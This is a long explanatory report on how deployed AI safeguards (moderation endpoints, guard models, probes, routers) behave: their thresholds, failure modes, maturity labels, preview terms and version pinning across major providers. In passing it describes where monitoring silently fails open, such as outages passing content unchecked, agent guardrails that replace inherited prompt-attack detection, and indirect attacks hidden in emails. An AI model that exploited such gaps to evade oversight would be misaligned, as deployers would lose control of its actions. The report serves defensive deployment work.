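# Maturity labels and stability guarantees for AI safeguards in production

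## Safeguards, thresholds and the promises attached to them

An AI safeguard is a component that detects, blocks, reroutes or reports unwanted inputs, outputs or actions of an AI system. Some safeguards look for hate speech or instructions for violence, others for personal data, and others for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules. Companies that build products on language models, called deployers here, rarely make all their own safeguards. They build in and rely on safeguards from a provider, which is often the firm that also supplies the language model.

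Suppose a shop runs its support chatbot on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes what happens when a customer sends a message. The safeguard checks the message against all the policies the shop has configured at the same time. If the message violates any of them, the customer gets a refusal that the shop wrote in advance, and Bedrock discards any work the language model has done. Otherwise the model answers, and the safeguard checks the answer too. It can then replace the answer, mask personal details in it, or pass it on unchanged.

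Most checks of this kind depend on a numerical threshold. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running small classifiers inside a live language model, gives an example with a detector for toxic comments. The detector scores each prompt, and the software stops any request that scores 0.5 or higher. A friendly thank-you for a recipe scored 0.025, and the model answered it. An insult scored 0.991, and the software stopped the request after a single token. Prompts that score close to the threshold, such as 0.48 or 0.52, cause more trouble because a slight change in the classifier can move them across it.

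### Forms of safeguard

A hosted moderation endpoint is a web service that scores text or images sent by the deployer, who never gets a copy of the model. OpenAI's endpoint is free and covers thirteen categories of harm. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category and a yes-or-no flag for the whole item. OpenAI can also return the scores together with a generated answer, but the language model still answers as usual, so it is up to the deployer's code to check the scores before anyone sees the text.

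An open-weight guard model is one that the deployer downloads and runs. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two such models, which take a written policy and the content and return a verdict with reasons. A gaming forum could write its own rule about posts on cheating and change it by editing the text. This approach is slower and takes more computing power, and OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better.

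A linear probe computes a score from a weighted sum of a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text inside the model. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in its Gemini models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. However, a probe fits the activations of one particular model.

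A router sends a flagged request to another model instead of blocking it. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that route risky requests to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, flagged biology requests now go to Claude Opus 5, and flagged requests about offensive hacking go to the older Opus 4.8. The switch is automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but companies that use the model through its API have to set it up. Until they do, flagged requests are refused.

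Real systems mix these forms. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade that uses a probe's score alone when it falls below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends the remaining requests to a full language model. The language model processed fewer than one request in ten, and the cascade missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone.

### Scores, thresholds and operating points

A safeguard gives each item x a score s(x) and flags the item when s(x) ≥ T, where T is the threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of harmful items it flags. Together, the two rates are the safeguard's operating point.

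For a real operating point, take a method that Anthropic runs on its own traffic. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, have Claude assess each conversation right after it responds. On Fable 5 the method catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Applied to an invented batch of 10,000 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, those rates give these counts:

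| | Flagged | Passed | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | false-positive rate 1% |
| Harmful prompts | 78 | 22 | 100 | true-positive rate 78% |

More than half of the 178 flags fall on harmless prompts, although the safeguard is wrong about only one harmless prompt in a hundred. Harmful requests are rare, so small movements in the false-positive rate matter a great deal: at 2% the same batch would produce 200 false alarms, still for 78 catches. (The 78% also measures agreement with another classifier, which has misses of its own. The share of truly harmful conversations that the method catches could be lower or higher.)

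Lowering T can only add flags, and it can add them in both rows. How far to lower it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares classifiers at thresholds that refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats, which would be about 10 prompts in the harmless row. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimizes a weighted sum of both error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms in everyday traffic. Microsoft gives deployers a coarser choice, based on whether harmful content is graded low, medium or high severity. The Low setting flags everything of low severity and above, while High flags only the most severe content. Microsoft's table calls Low the "least restrictive" setting, which seems to contradict the behaviour the table describes, and a deployer who relied on that label would get the opposite of what they wanted.

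An operating point also holds only for a particular population of prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on a separate set of prompts that merely sound harmful, such as questions about how to kill a frozen computer program. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of them. A provider's published false-positive rate may therefore be accurate but still be a poor guide for a deployer whose customers write about security, medicine or crime fiction.

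Researchers often summarize a classifier with a different number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one:

AUROC = P( s(harmful) > s(harmless) ), with ties counted as half.

The batch in the table contains 100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000 such pairs, and the AUROC is the fraction ranked in the right order. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The toxicity probes in *Undercurrent* reached 0.82 to 0.85, so the harmless comment got the higher score in roughly one pair out of six. The formula doesn't include the threshold T, so AUROC is useful for comparing classifiers before anyone has picked a threshold, but it is a poor guide to how a deployed safeguard behaves. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*,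 point out that an update that shifts every score by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged but can still move harmless prompts across the threshold.

### Failing open and failing closed

A safeguard fails open when it wrongly lets something through, and fails closed when it wrongly blocks something. Engineers use the terms mostly for how a safeguard behaves during an outage, which the providers have chosen to handle differently.

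Microsoft's filter fails open. If it is down or too slow, Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains, the request completes anyway without filtering. The reply carries the ordinary success code, and only an error note inside one of its fields reveals that nobody checked the text. Redpanda, a data-streaming company that sells a gateway between applications and AI models, does the reverse: when the gateway can't finish a check, it rejects the request. Anthropic's router also ends up closed. If the model that should take over a flagged request is overloaded, the refusal stands, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells deployers to reserve enough capacity on the second model for the refusals they expect. OpenAI leaves the choice to the deployer. Its moderation result can contain an error where the scores should be, and a program that ignores the error has chosen to fail open, perhaps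 without its author noticing. (OpenAI's sample code stops with an exception.)

Whether a system should stop responding when its filter times out depends on how much harm the filter prevents. A homework helper that stops will annoy thousands of pupils and prevent very little harm, but a system that can help with virology should stop.

A safeguard can also fail open or closed while running normally, because its scores have shifted relative to the threshold. Shire and Kim count a probe as failing closed when its false-positive rate at least doubles, and as failing open when that rate falls by at least half. This kind of failure is worse than an outage in one respect, because it produces no error note that a program could check for.

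### Interface, decisions, availability

A deployer who has picked a threshold, tested it and shipped a product tends to assume that the safeguard will stay the same. This assumption combines three separate promises. The first is a stable interface, where requests go to the same address in the same format and replies have the same fields. The second is stable decisions, so that a prompt that passed in March still passes in June. The third is availability, meaning that the service responds to requests and the provider doesn't withdraw it.

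Software companies have long made promises about interfaces. OpenAI promises in its *API Overview* to avoid breaking changes within a major version "whenever reasonably possible", and lists changes it considers harmless, such as new optional parameters or fields in a different order. It also says that model behaviour may change between snapshots (fixed, named versions of a model), and advises deployers to pin a version and run their own tests. OGX, an AI application platform, defines the stability levels of its interfaces by routes, parameters and return types, so a classifier could reverse half its verdicts without changing anything those levels cover.

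A model can disappear even if the interface used to reach it stays stable. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, tells its users that "model availability is separate from API versioning". Cloud contracts commonly specify a figure for uptime, but whether the service will still exist in two years usually depends on how much notice the provider gives before ending it.

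Guarantees cluster around interfaces and availability mostly because people can write those down and check them, for example by testing whether a reply contains a given field or whether the server answered. Decisions have no comparable specification, since no one can list the correct verdict for every prompt a user might type. In OpenAI's account of how it builds traditional moderation classifiers, people label thousands of examples under a policy, and the classifier infers a boundary from the labels without ever seeing the policy. Retraining on better examples moves that boundary. The provider may have good evidence that the new boundary is better on average and still be unable to say which of a deployer's prompts will be classified differently. It could promise identical decisions by keeping the old model running, at some expense, but that promise would cover only that model and last only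 as long as the model does.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint can keep the same output format while its scores change. In its moderation guide, OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the model behind the endpoint and warns that policies built on the scores "may need recalibration over time". Each score will still be a number between 0 and 1 in the same field, but a deployer who blocks messages at 0.7 may find that the same threshold blocks a different set of messages after an upgrade.

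Ordinary monitoring won't necessarily catch this. Web services mark each reply with a status code, and operators watch the share of codes that signal an error. When a classifier on Fable 5 declines a request, the reply is what Anthropic calls "a successful HTTP 200 response", with the refusal recorded in a field inside, so the error rate would stay flat even if refusals doubled overnight. Microsoft returns an error code, 400, when it blocks a prompt, so a jump in blocked prompts would raise the error rate, but operators could mistake a drop for an improvement in the service.

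### Why freezing a safeguard does not settle it

Freezing a safeguard to keep its decisions stable may well be the right policy for a few weeks, but it fails over years, partly because people are working to get around the safeguard. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that when Fable 5 returned to service on 1 July 2026 after a suspension, it came with a new classifier aimed at a recently discovered jailbreak. The old classifiers would have kept missing that jailbreak if left unchanged. AWS cites new attacks as one reason it automatically updates the models behind its guardrails, and in the same note recommends that customers keep testing.

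Language and policy also change without any attacker. A classifier trained before a slang term for a drug caught on won't recognize the term. If a platform changes its policy on whether to allow frank discussion of eating disorders, it has to retrain a traditional classifier to judge the same posts differently.

Freezing a safeguard fixes the function from prompts to scores but not the error rates, which also depend on the prompts. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on very long ones. If a deployer's customers start pasting in whole documents, the error rates change even though nobody has modified the safeguard.

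Some safeguards are deliberately too broad at launch. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked so that it could release the model for other uses sooner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, took comments from experts, built new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology requests that fell back to a weaker model dropped by about 85%, which should help users such as students asking about cells and patients asking about lab results. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for harmful requests, saying only that it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on them.

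The same update could break a company's product. If a company had relied on the broad launch classifier to keep its assistant away from medical questions, the assistant would have started answering them in August, even though the company hadn't changed its own code.

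## What experimental, preview, beta and general availability commit a provider to

The maturity label beside a feature's name (experimental, alpha, beta or preview) is usually the closest thing a customer has to a statement of which changes the provider has promised not to make. A feature with no label normally has general availability (GA), which means the provider offers it for production use under its normal support terms. Software companies settled on these terms well before anyone sold guardrails for language models, and the promises behind them mostly concern uptime, support and removal.

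### Where the labels come from

Amazon's server-rental service, EC2, carried a beta label until October 2008. According to InfoQ's *Amazon's EC2 Switches from Beta to Production* (2008), the main change when it lost the label was a service level agreement (SLA). Amazon guaranteed 99.95% availability, which allows a little over four hours of downtime a year, and offered customers credits if it fell short, but the agreement did not require it to improve the servers.

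Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, has a more explicit scheme. The name of each interface version includes its stage, which determines how long the version can last. New features also come with a switch that is on or off by default, depending on the stage.

| Stage | Example | Feature switch | When an interface version can disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha (experimental) | v1alpha1 | Off until the user turns it on | In any release, without notice |
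| Beta (pre-release) | v1beta1 | On, but the user can turn it off | Nine months or three minor releases after deprecation, whichever is longer |
| GA (stable) | v1 | No longer works, because the feature is always on | Never within the same major version |

Kubernetes developers must also start retiring a beta version no later than nine months or three minor releases after introducing it, even if it works well. Otherwise people would keep building production systems on it, and the end of support would disrupt them all.

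Under the scheme, once an element is part of a version, developers may not remove it from that version or significantly change its behaviour, whatever the stage. An alpha version may be withdrawn at short notice, but any significant change to its behaviour requires a new version name, such as v1alpha2. The preview terms of the big AI providers contain no comparable promise.

Some Kubernetes developers doubt that users keep track of the stages. Kubernetes' *KEP-5241*, a proposal for stricter rules on beta features, calls it "unrealistic" to expect everyone to know the stage of every option. On this view, users only notice whether they had to switch on an explicit alpha feature or whether their production system accepted something by default. Similarly, if a guardrail such as a filter is on by default, people will probably rely on it in production whatever its label.

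In October 2014, Google Cloud (2014) dropped "preview" and two similar stages as confusing and replaced them with alpha and beta. Six years later, Google Cloud's *And then there were two* (2020) announced that new products would launch in either Preview or GA. Today Google Cloud offers no SLA and no technical support commitment for Preview products. They are meant for test environments unless Google states otherwise. Preview lasts about six months on average. GA products are open to all customers, ready for production and covered by an SLA where one applies.

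The meaning of "experimental" is less consistent across providers. Google uses it for the first stage of its Maps Platform, before Preview, and has no SLA or support obligations in either stage. AWS puts "beta", "preview", "pre-release" and "experimental" under the same terms, so the choice of label doesn't change the contract. Microsoft normally treats an "experimental" feature as an Early Access Preview, which customers may test internally but may not use in production or share with a third party. These terms are stricter than those for Microsoft's ordinary previews.

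### What the preview terms exclude

All three cloud providers disclaim most of what a deployer would want from a safeguard, though not in quite the same way.

| | Microsoft | Google Cloud | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production use | Forbidden for early-access previews, advised against for others | Test environments only, unless Google states otherwise | Evaluation only, unless AWS states otherwise |
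| SLA | None, unless a separate agreement provides one | None | None |
| Support or warranty | "As is"; customer support may not cover it | No support commitment | "As is", with no warranty |
| Change or withdrawal | At any time, without notice | Outside the deprecation policy | At any time |

Microsoft's documents leave some doubt about whether previews can be used in production. In its preview terms, last updated in November 2026, Microsoft describes previews of generative AI features as "not intended" for production. A classifier that scores text isn't obviously a generative AI feature, so a deployer has to check the notice attached to the particular control. In the standard notice in the documentation for Foundry, its AI platform, Microsoft doesn't recommend previews for production workloads, but it doesn't forbid them.

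Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* are stricter by default. They allow customers to use these products only for evaluation and testing, unless Google permits more in writing. The restriction doesn't apply to "Paid Generative AI Preview Products" or to a list of models on Google's agent platform, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a company can build a commercial product on a listed preview model. The list includes no safety classifier, so whether a preview safeguard is exempt may depend on whether Google charges for it.

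Google Cloud clarified in May 2026 that using a preview feature within a generally available service doesn't cancel Google's unrelated commitments for that service. A customer who puts a preview filter in front of a model therefore keeps the SLA on the model, but the clarification doesn't extend that SLA to the filter.

Two clauses in AWS's terms matter especially for safeguards. Under the first, a deployer who built on a preview automatically loses access to it when the GA version comes out, and their content might not carry over. The second restricts what customers can publish. AWS lets them publish benchmarks of its services if they include enough detail for others to repeat the tests, but it treats observations of a preview's performance as its confidential information. A deployer who finds that a preview filter misses half of all jailbreaks may use that finding internally but may not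 warn anyone else, so public evidence on AWS previews will come mostly from AWS.

AWS also limits its liability for a preview to what the customer paid for it in the previous twelve months, so its liability for a free preview is zero.

GA improves the terms but doesn't guarantee any particular decision. Microsoft reserves the right to make "commercially reasonable changes" to every online service, including those in GA. It also requires customers to design every application so that a failure of the service doesn't reduce safety below a reasonable level. OpenAI's labels differ most clearly in how much notice customers get before a model is retired. OpenAI promises at least six months for most GA models but may give only two weeks for a preview model.

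Most of these terms have little effect when the deployer downloads the safeguard, as with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, its Guardrails library or NVIDIA's open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails. The deployer provides the servers and is responsible for uptime, and the supplier can't alter or withdraw a copy that is already running. A pre-release label on such software mainly means that the next release may break existing code or that bugs may go unfixed. As with a hosted safeguard, how well it detects anything remains an open question.

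### Microsoft Foundry, control by control

Foundry hosts models and agents. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by calling other software. A guardrail in Foundry is a named collection of controls, each of which specifies a risk, where to check for it, and what to do if it is found. For a model, controls can check the user's input and the final output. For an agent, they can also check the tool call, which is the action and data the agent proposes to send to another program, and that program's response.

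Microsoft marks the controls that are in preview, so an unmarked control counts as GA. In June 2026 the list looked like this:

| Control | On models | On agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, sexual content, self-harm, violence | GA | Preview |
| User prompt attacks and indirect attacks | GA | Preview |
| Protected (for example, copyrighted) text and code | GA | Preview |
| Personally identifiable information | Preview | Preview |
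| Task adherence | Preview | Preview |
| Spotlighting | Preview | No effect |
| Groundedness | Preview | No effect |

Indirect attacks are instructions that an attacker hides in a document or email for the model to read. Spotlighting is an extra defence against them. Groundedness detection looks for statements the model made up. Task adherence checks whether an agent's planned action matches the user's request.

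Every working entry in the agent column is a preview because Microsoft labels all use of guardrails on agents as preview. Even the hate filter, which is GA on a plain model, is a preview when an agent uses it. Microsoft had already made prompt agents, which developers define through instructions and settings, generally available, and Microsoft (2026) expected hosted agents, which run the developer's own code, to follow by early July. A company could therefore put a GA agent into production in June with only preview guardrails available for it.

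A developer can add either control in the last two rows, spotlighting or groundedness, to a guardrail and apply that guardrail to an agent, but the control will have no effect there. Suppose a company applies one guardrail with spotlighting both to a model that summarizes reports and to an agent that reads suppliers' emails and prepares payments. Spotlighting protects the model but not the agent, which is the one that reads outsiders' emails and has access to money. Microsoft documents this beside the table and in a troubleshooting list under "Guardrail not applying to agent", but a developer is likely to consult that list only after noticing a problem.

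Microsoft's promotional material makes the mistake easier to make. In a post on securing agents, Microsoft recommends its prompt-attack detector "with Spotlighting" against hidden instructions. slbird's *Foundry Control Plane* (2025), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, lists groundedness among the controls it says keep agents accurate and within bounds. According to the table published some months later, that control has no effect on agents.

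Assigning a guardrail to an agent in Foundry can also remove protections. An agent without its own guardrail inherits the one on its underlying model, but a guardrail assigned to the agent replaces the inherited one completely. In Microsoft's example, the model and the agent each have a violence control on input and output only, at different settings. Foundry applies the agent's setting at those two points and does not scan tool calls or tool responses for violence. A developer who creates a guardrail just to add task adherence could therefore remove the prompt-attack detection that the agent had before.

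How long a control stays in preview is hard to predict. Microsoft announced groundedness detection in the same post as the preview of its detector for indirect attacks. The attack detector later reached general availability on models, but groundedness detection was still in preview in mid-2026. ESG's *AI Content Safety Controls for Azure AI Foundry* records that Microsoft announced spotlighting and real-time task adherence at its 2025 Build conference. Both were still in preview about a year later.

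### Support and accuracy

A provider can move a safeguard from preview to GA by fixing its bugs, adding support staff and signing an SLA, without improving its detection. The published stage definitions don't set a minimum detection rate. Microsoft's table lists each control's stage but not its error rate.

An uptime guarantee can matter much less than a filter's detection rate. In an invented example, a GA filter runs 99.95% of the time and catches 60% of harmful requests while running, and a preview filter runs 99% of the time and catches 90%, with the same false-positive rate. If everything passes during an outage and attackers don't time their attempts to coincide with one, the GA filter stops about 60 of every 100 harmful requests and the preview filter about 89. The preview filter would have to be down about a third of the time to do as badly. If the detection rates were swapped, the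 GA filter would stop far more, but a deployer can't tell from the maturity labels which filter has the higher rate.

A safeguard can be in full commercial use and still be very inaccurate by ordinary standards, as Anthropic's deliberately broad launch classifier for Fable 5 was on biology questions.

Products that use the same classifier can also have different labels. In May 2026 the automation company UiPath released a harmful-content guardrail for its customers' agents, which UiPath's *May 2026* (2026) lists as a public preview "powered by Azure AI Content Safety". The same Microsoft service powers the hate and violence filters that are GA on Foundry models. UiPath's label describes how finished its own integration is, not how finished the classifier is.

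### Grading a safeguard on separate axes

A single maturity label can't convey how good the public evidence of detection is, whether decisions stay stable, what support the provider owes, and how much notice it must give before a change or withdrawal. A separate grade for each of these four would serve deployers better.

Task Adherence makes a good test case because it covers a fairly new risk. katelynrothney's *Keeping Agents on Track* (2025), another post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, explains how it works. The developer's program sends it the conversation, the tools available to the agent and the call that the agent is about to make. It returns a yes or no on whether the call departs from the instructions, with a reason if it does. Microsoft (2026) still listed it as a preview in April. From the announcement and Microsoft's general preview terms, its grades would be:

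| Axis | What would earn a high grade | Task Adherence | Who could raise the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection evidence | Error rates on a described test set that others can rerun | Low: the announcement has two sample replies and no error rates | Microsoft, or a deployer for its own use |
| Behavioural stability | A fixed version for a stated period | Low: Microsoft may change a preview at any time | Microsoft |
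| Support | An SLA and a duty to fix faults | Low: "as is", outside the SLA, support not assured | Microsoft, perhaps by separate agreement |
| Notice | A stated minimum period | Low: none required | Microsoft |

Here the preview label is a fair summary because every grade is low, but the grades can change separately. A travel company could collect a thousand of its agent's past tool calls, have staff mark the ones that broke the customer's instructions, and measure how many Task Adherence catches. The company would then have better evidence than the announcement provides, but the other three grades would stay the same. By contrast, Foundry's hate filter on a plain model has GA support terms, but the same overview gives no error rate for it.

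Task Adherence's stability is harder to judge because it returns only a yes-or-no answer, so a deployer sees drift only when answers change. With a classifier that returns a score, the deployer can see drift before many decisions change, for instance when harmless calls that used to score 0.2 start scoring 0.4.

### Whether to rely on a preview safeguard

Sometimes a preview feature is the only safeguard that covers a risk. An ordinary content filter won't flag a travel assistant that books a flight well over the customer's budget, because the booking contains no offensive text. In mid-2026 all of Foundry's checks on tool calls were previews, so a company that refused previews would have run its agents without those checks. The wait for general availability could easily have been more than a year.

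Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* advises against using previews in production, but also warns that customers who go without "content filtering (preview)" run a higher risk of exposing users to harmful content. Both warnings are reasonable, but they leave customers to decide whether it is worse to use a filter without an SLA or to have no filter. In its terms for preview models, Microsoft also cautions that these models may be easier to jailbreak and tells customers to take protective measures, including using its Content Safety tools.

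If a request has to pass two filters, only the harmful requests that both miss get through. Adding an unproven filter therefore can't increase the number of misses, although it will probably add false alarms. This holds only if the new filter runs in addition to the existing one. In Foundry it may not, because an agent's new guardrail replaces the one it inherited.

The first argument against relying on a safeguard before general availability is that, under the contract, the provider may change or remove it at any time. The Kubernetes project's concern about betas also applies, because each month of use adds code and habits that depend on something the provider never promised to keep. I think the more serious danger is what a team does because the safeguard is there.

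Managers might let an agent send payments without approval because they expect Task Adherence to catch its mistakes. If the control then fails silently, the company is worse off than if it had never had the control and had kept a person approving payments.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the deployer would run the agent the same way without the safeguard. If so, a preview control probably reduces the risk, and losing it would return the deployer to its earlier level of risk. If the control is the only reason anyone considers the agent safe enough, its missing commitments matter a great deal, and a GA label would supply only some of them.

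Teams that want neither to rely on a preview nor to refuse it can run it in log-only mode, keep a GA layer beside it, decide in advance what happens in an outage, and use company policy to block unapproved previews, although each of these measures has a drawback.

Running a safeguard in log-only mode records what it would have blocked without blocking it. This doesn't disrupt users and produces the missing detection evidence, but it also protects nobody. On Foundry, Microsoft offers a log-only setting, called "Annotate", for models but not for agents, but developers can call the Task Adherence service from their own code and log the answer. Microsoft bars early-access previews from live environments even if they block nothing, and AWS advises against putting sensitive data through a preview, which rules out many real customer conversations. Replaying old requests in a test environment, with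 personal details removed, avoids most of these problems.

A second GA layer works well where one exists. On a plain model, the GA detector for indirect attacks can run alongside spotlighting. Microsoft also lets administrators require minimum controls on every model deployment in a subscription, but that requirement may not apply to an agent with its own guardrail, since the agent's guardrail overrides the model's. Task adherence has no GA counterpart in the table, so the second layer has to be ordinary software, such as a spending limit or a rule that a person approves any payment to a new account. Such rules are crude, but they don't need retraining and their behaviour doesn't drift.

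If Task Adherence has an outage, the plan might let an AI travel agent keep searching for flights while holding bookings for a person to review. The plan should also cover the provider discontinuing the preview, which would make the loss permanent. A team isn't ready to depend on the preview until it knows what its product would do the day after losing it.

Blocking previews by policy on Foundry can remove protection. One of the two methods Microsoft describes, a tag on the account, hides preview features in the web portal but doesn't block the underlying operations. The other, custom access roles, does block them, and Microsoft's list of preview features to block this way includes Content Safety. The suggested entry covers all Content Safety operations, so an administrator who copies it to keep unfinished features out of production could stop the company's own programs from calling the safety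 service. Administrators can block individual operations instead, and should do so for safeguards. A sensible policy blocks previews by default, exempts particular safeguards after a test, and gives each exemption an owner and a review date.

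## What a version number holds fixed

A team that tests a safeguard before relying on it gets results for one version. Whether those results still apply six months later depends on what the version number in the team's code refers to. It may refer to the classifier itself, only the request format, or only the team's settings.

### The parts that can change separately

A safeguard has at least seven parts that can change independently. One is the classifier's weights, the numbers it learned in training and uses to compute scores. Another is the host model, the language model whose activations or outputs the safeguard reads.

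| Part | Example of a change | Who can change it | Can the deployer pin it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply format | A renamed field | Provider | Usually, through an API version |
| Category list | Hate detection extended from text to images | Provider | Only together with the classifier |
| Classifier weights | Retraining on new examples | Provider if hosted, deployer if downloaded | Only with a snapshot or a download |
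| Policy text | A reworded rule on medical advice | Whoever wrote it | If the deployer wrote it |
| Threshold | Blocking at 0.6 instead of 0.7 | Deployer, if the safeguard returns scores | Yes, but the scores may shift under it |
| Default settings | A filter that starts blocking milder content | Provider | Yes, by setting every option explicitly |
| Host model | A chatbot moves to a newer model | Deployer, or the provider at retirement | Until the provider retires it |

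A category can change without getting a new name. Only six of the thirteen categories in OpenAI's moderation guide work on images. When a deployer sends an image without text, the other seven get a score of 0. If OpenAI extended its hate category to images, a photo-sharing site would start to see nonzero scores in a field that had always contained 0.

Thresholds are harder to pin when the safeguard returns grades. Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service, grades text as 0, 2, 4 or 6 for severity by default. A deployer can decide to block everything from 4 upwards and never touch that setting again. But the classifier determines what counts as a 2 and what counts as a 4, so retraining can move the boundary. (In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*, *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), a customer reports a drop of this kind in Azure's filters with unchanged settings.)

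Default settings are easy to pin, but many teams don't pin them. According to Microsoft, the default filter on Azure's generative models blocks medium- and high-severity content in all four harm categories. A deployer who sets those same values explicitly gets the same behaviour today and keeps the settings if Microsoft later changes the default.

Microsoft lets customers opt a deployment out of automatic upgrades to the host model. The deployment then keeps its model until that model is retired, when the deployment stops accepting requests. If customers accept the upgrades, their output filter may flag more or fewer answers even if nobody has changed the filter, because the new model writes different answers.

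### OpenAI's alias and snapshot

OpenAI offers its moderation model as a snapshot, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, which names one fixed model, and as an alias, omni-moderation-latest, which OpenAI can point at a newer model at any time. According to OpenAI's *omni-moderation*, snapshots let developers lock in a version so that "performance and behavior remain consistent".

In May 2026, twenty months after the model's release, that page still listed only one snapshot. The alias and the snapshot name therefore led to the same model, and a deployer would have noticed no difference between them. The choice will matter once OpenAI releases a successor, because the alias can then switch to the new model while the snapshot name still leads to the old one.

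OpenAI's guide still included its warning about recalibration in late November 2026. All its sample code requests omni-moderation-latest, so a developer who copies the code also uses the alias, probably without thinking about it.

The snapshot seems to fix OpenAI's built-in yes-or-no flags as well as the scores. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes both as outputs of the model, but it doesn't give the thresholds behind the flags. It measures accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. This area summarizes performance across all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The snapshot scored 0.950 for sexual content but only 0.637 for threatening harassment, on data available at its release in 2024. These figures show a deployer which categories are weak, but the deployer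 still has to measure the false-positive rate at its own threshold.

Portkey's *Moderations*, which reproduces OpenAI's old API instructions, lists two aliases for OpenAI's retired text-only moderation models. OpenAI upgraded text-moderation-latest automatically. Despite its name, text-moderation-stable could also change, though OpenAI promised notice before updating it.

In a notice posted in the forum thread *Moderation Model Changed*, OpenAI told customers that the "latest" model would change the next day and suggested "stable" to anyone who preferred a static version. The customer who posted the notice had never named a model in their requests and asked whether the change affected them. According to the instructions that Portkey reproduces, the default was "latest", so the change did affect them.

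### Bedrock's numbered versions and tiers

AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* defines a version in Amazon Bedrock as a snapshot of a guardrail, which a deployer creates when satisfied with "a set of configurations". These configurations include which filters are on, how strict they are, and which topics the assistant must refuse. If a colleague later edits the working draft, a version already in production keeps its old settings.

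A numbered version helps protect a company from its own mistakes. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* requires one for guardrails that a company enforces across all its accounts, so that individual accounts can't alter the configuration. It doesn't guarantee that the classifiers will stay the same.

Since June 2025, deployers have also been able to choose between two classifier tiers. The Classic tier keeps the established filters, which support English, French and Spanish. The Standard tier supports more than 60 languages and handles typing errors and manipulated prompts better, but it may be slightly slower and may process requests in another AWS region. AWS left every existing guardrail on Classic when it introduced the tiers (AWS, *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025).

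In AWS's own tests, Standard improved the true-positive rate (TPR) for prompt attacks by 30% and balanced accuracy by 16%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive rate and the share of harmless items that pass. With FPR as the false-positive rate:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (TPR + 1 − FPR).

If both gains are in percentage points, which AWS doesn't specify, the false-positive rate must have fallen by about 2 points, since ½ × (30 + 2) = 16. For harmful content in general, AWS reports gains of "more than" 15% and 7%, which would allow a small rise in false positives. Either way, moving to Standard changes the deployer's operating point.

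AWS's contextual grounding check scores how well an answer matches a source the deployer supplies, and it blocks answers that score below a threshold the deployer sets. One reason to stay on the Classic tier, according to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, is that the deployer tuned its grounding thresholds for Classic and hasn't re-tested them against Standard. Classic applies strict grounding only, while Standard also supports answers that reason about the source or discuss it conversationally. The same answer could therefore score, for example, 0.6 on Classic and 0.8 on Standard, so a threshold of 0.7 would block it only on Classic.

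AWS gives this advice only for grounding checks, but the reasoning applies to any threshold tuned on one classifier and then used with another.

An opt-in tier gives the deployer more control than an alias. With an alias, the provider decides when the model changes. The deployer's code stays the same, so the change won't show up in a code review, and the deployer can't return to the old model unless the provider still offers it under another name. With tiers, both classifiers are available at once. A deployer can send the same prompts to each and compare the results, then upgrade the content filters and leave the denied topics on Classic for another month.

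A deployer can also move back from Standard to Classic. Standard accepts topic definitions of up to 1,000 characters and Classic only 200, so the deployer must first shorten any definitions that exceed Classic's limit.

Choosing a tier still lets customers control only the move from one tier to the other. In November 2025 AWS upgraded the classifiers within the Standard tier to handle code better, "without requiring changes to existing configurations", according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases* (2025) explains that the content filters now catch harmful content in comments, variable names and text strings in a program.

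Neither notice mentions numbered versions. But a numbered version is an existing configuration, and AWS has said that it automatically updates the models behind its guardrails. A Standard-tier version that a deployer froze in October was therefore very probably using different classifiers by December. This is an inference, which AWS could confirm or correct in its documentation.

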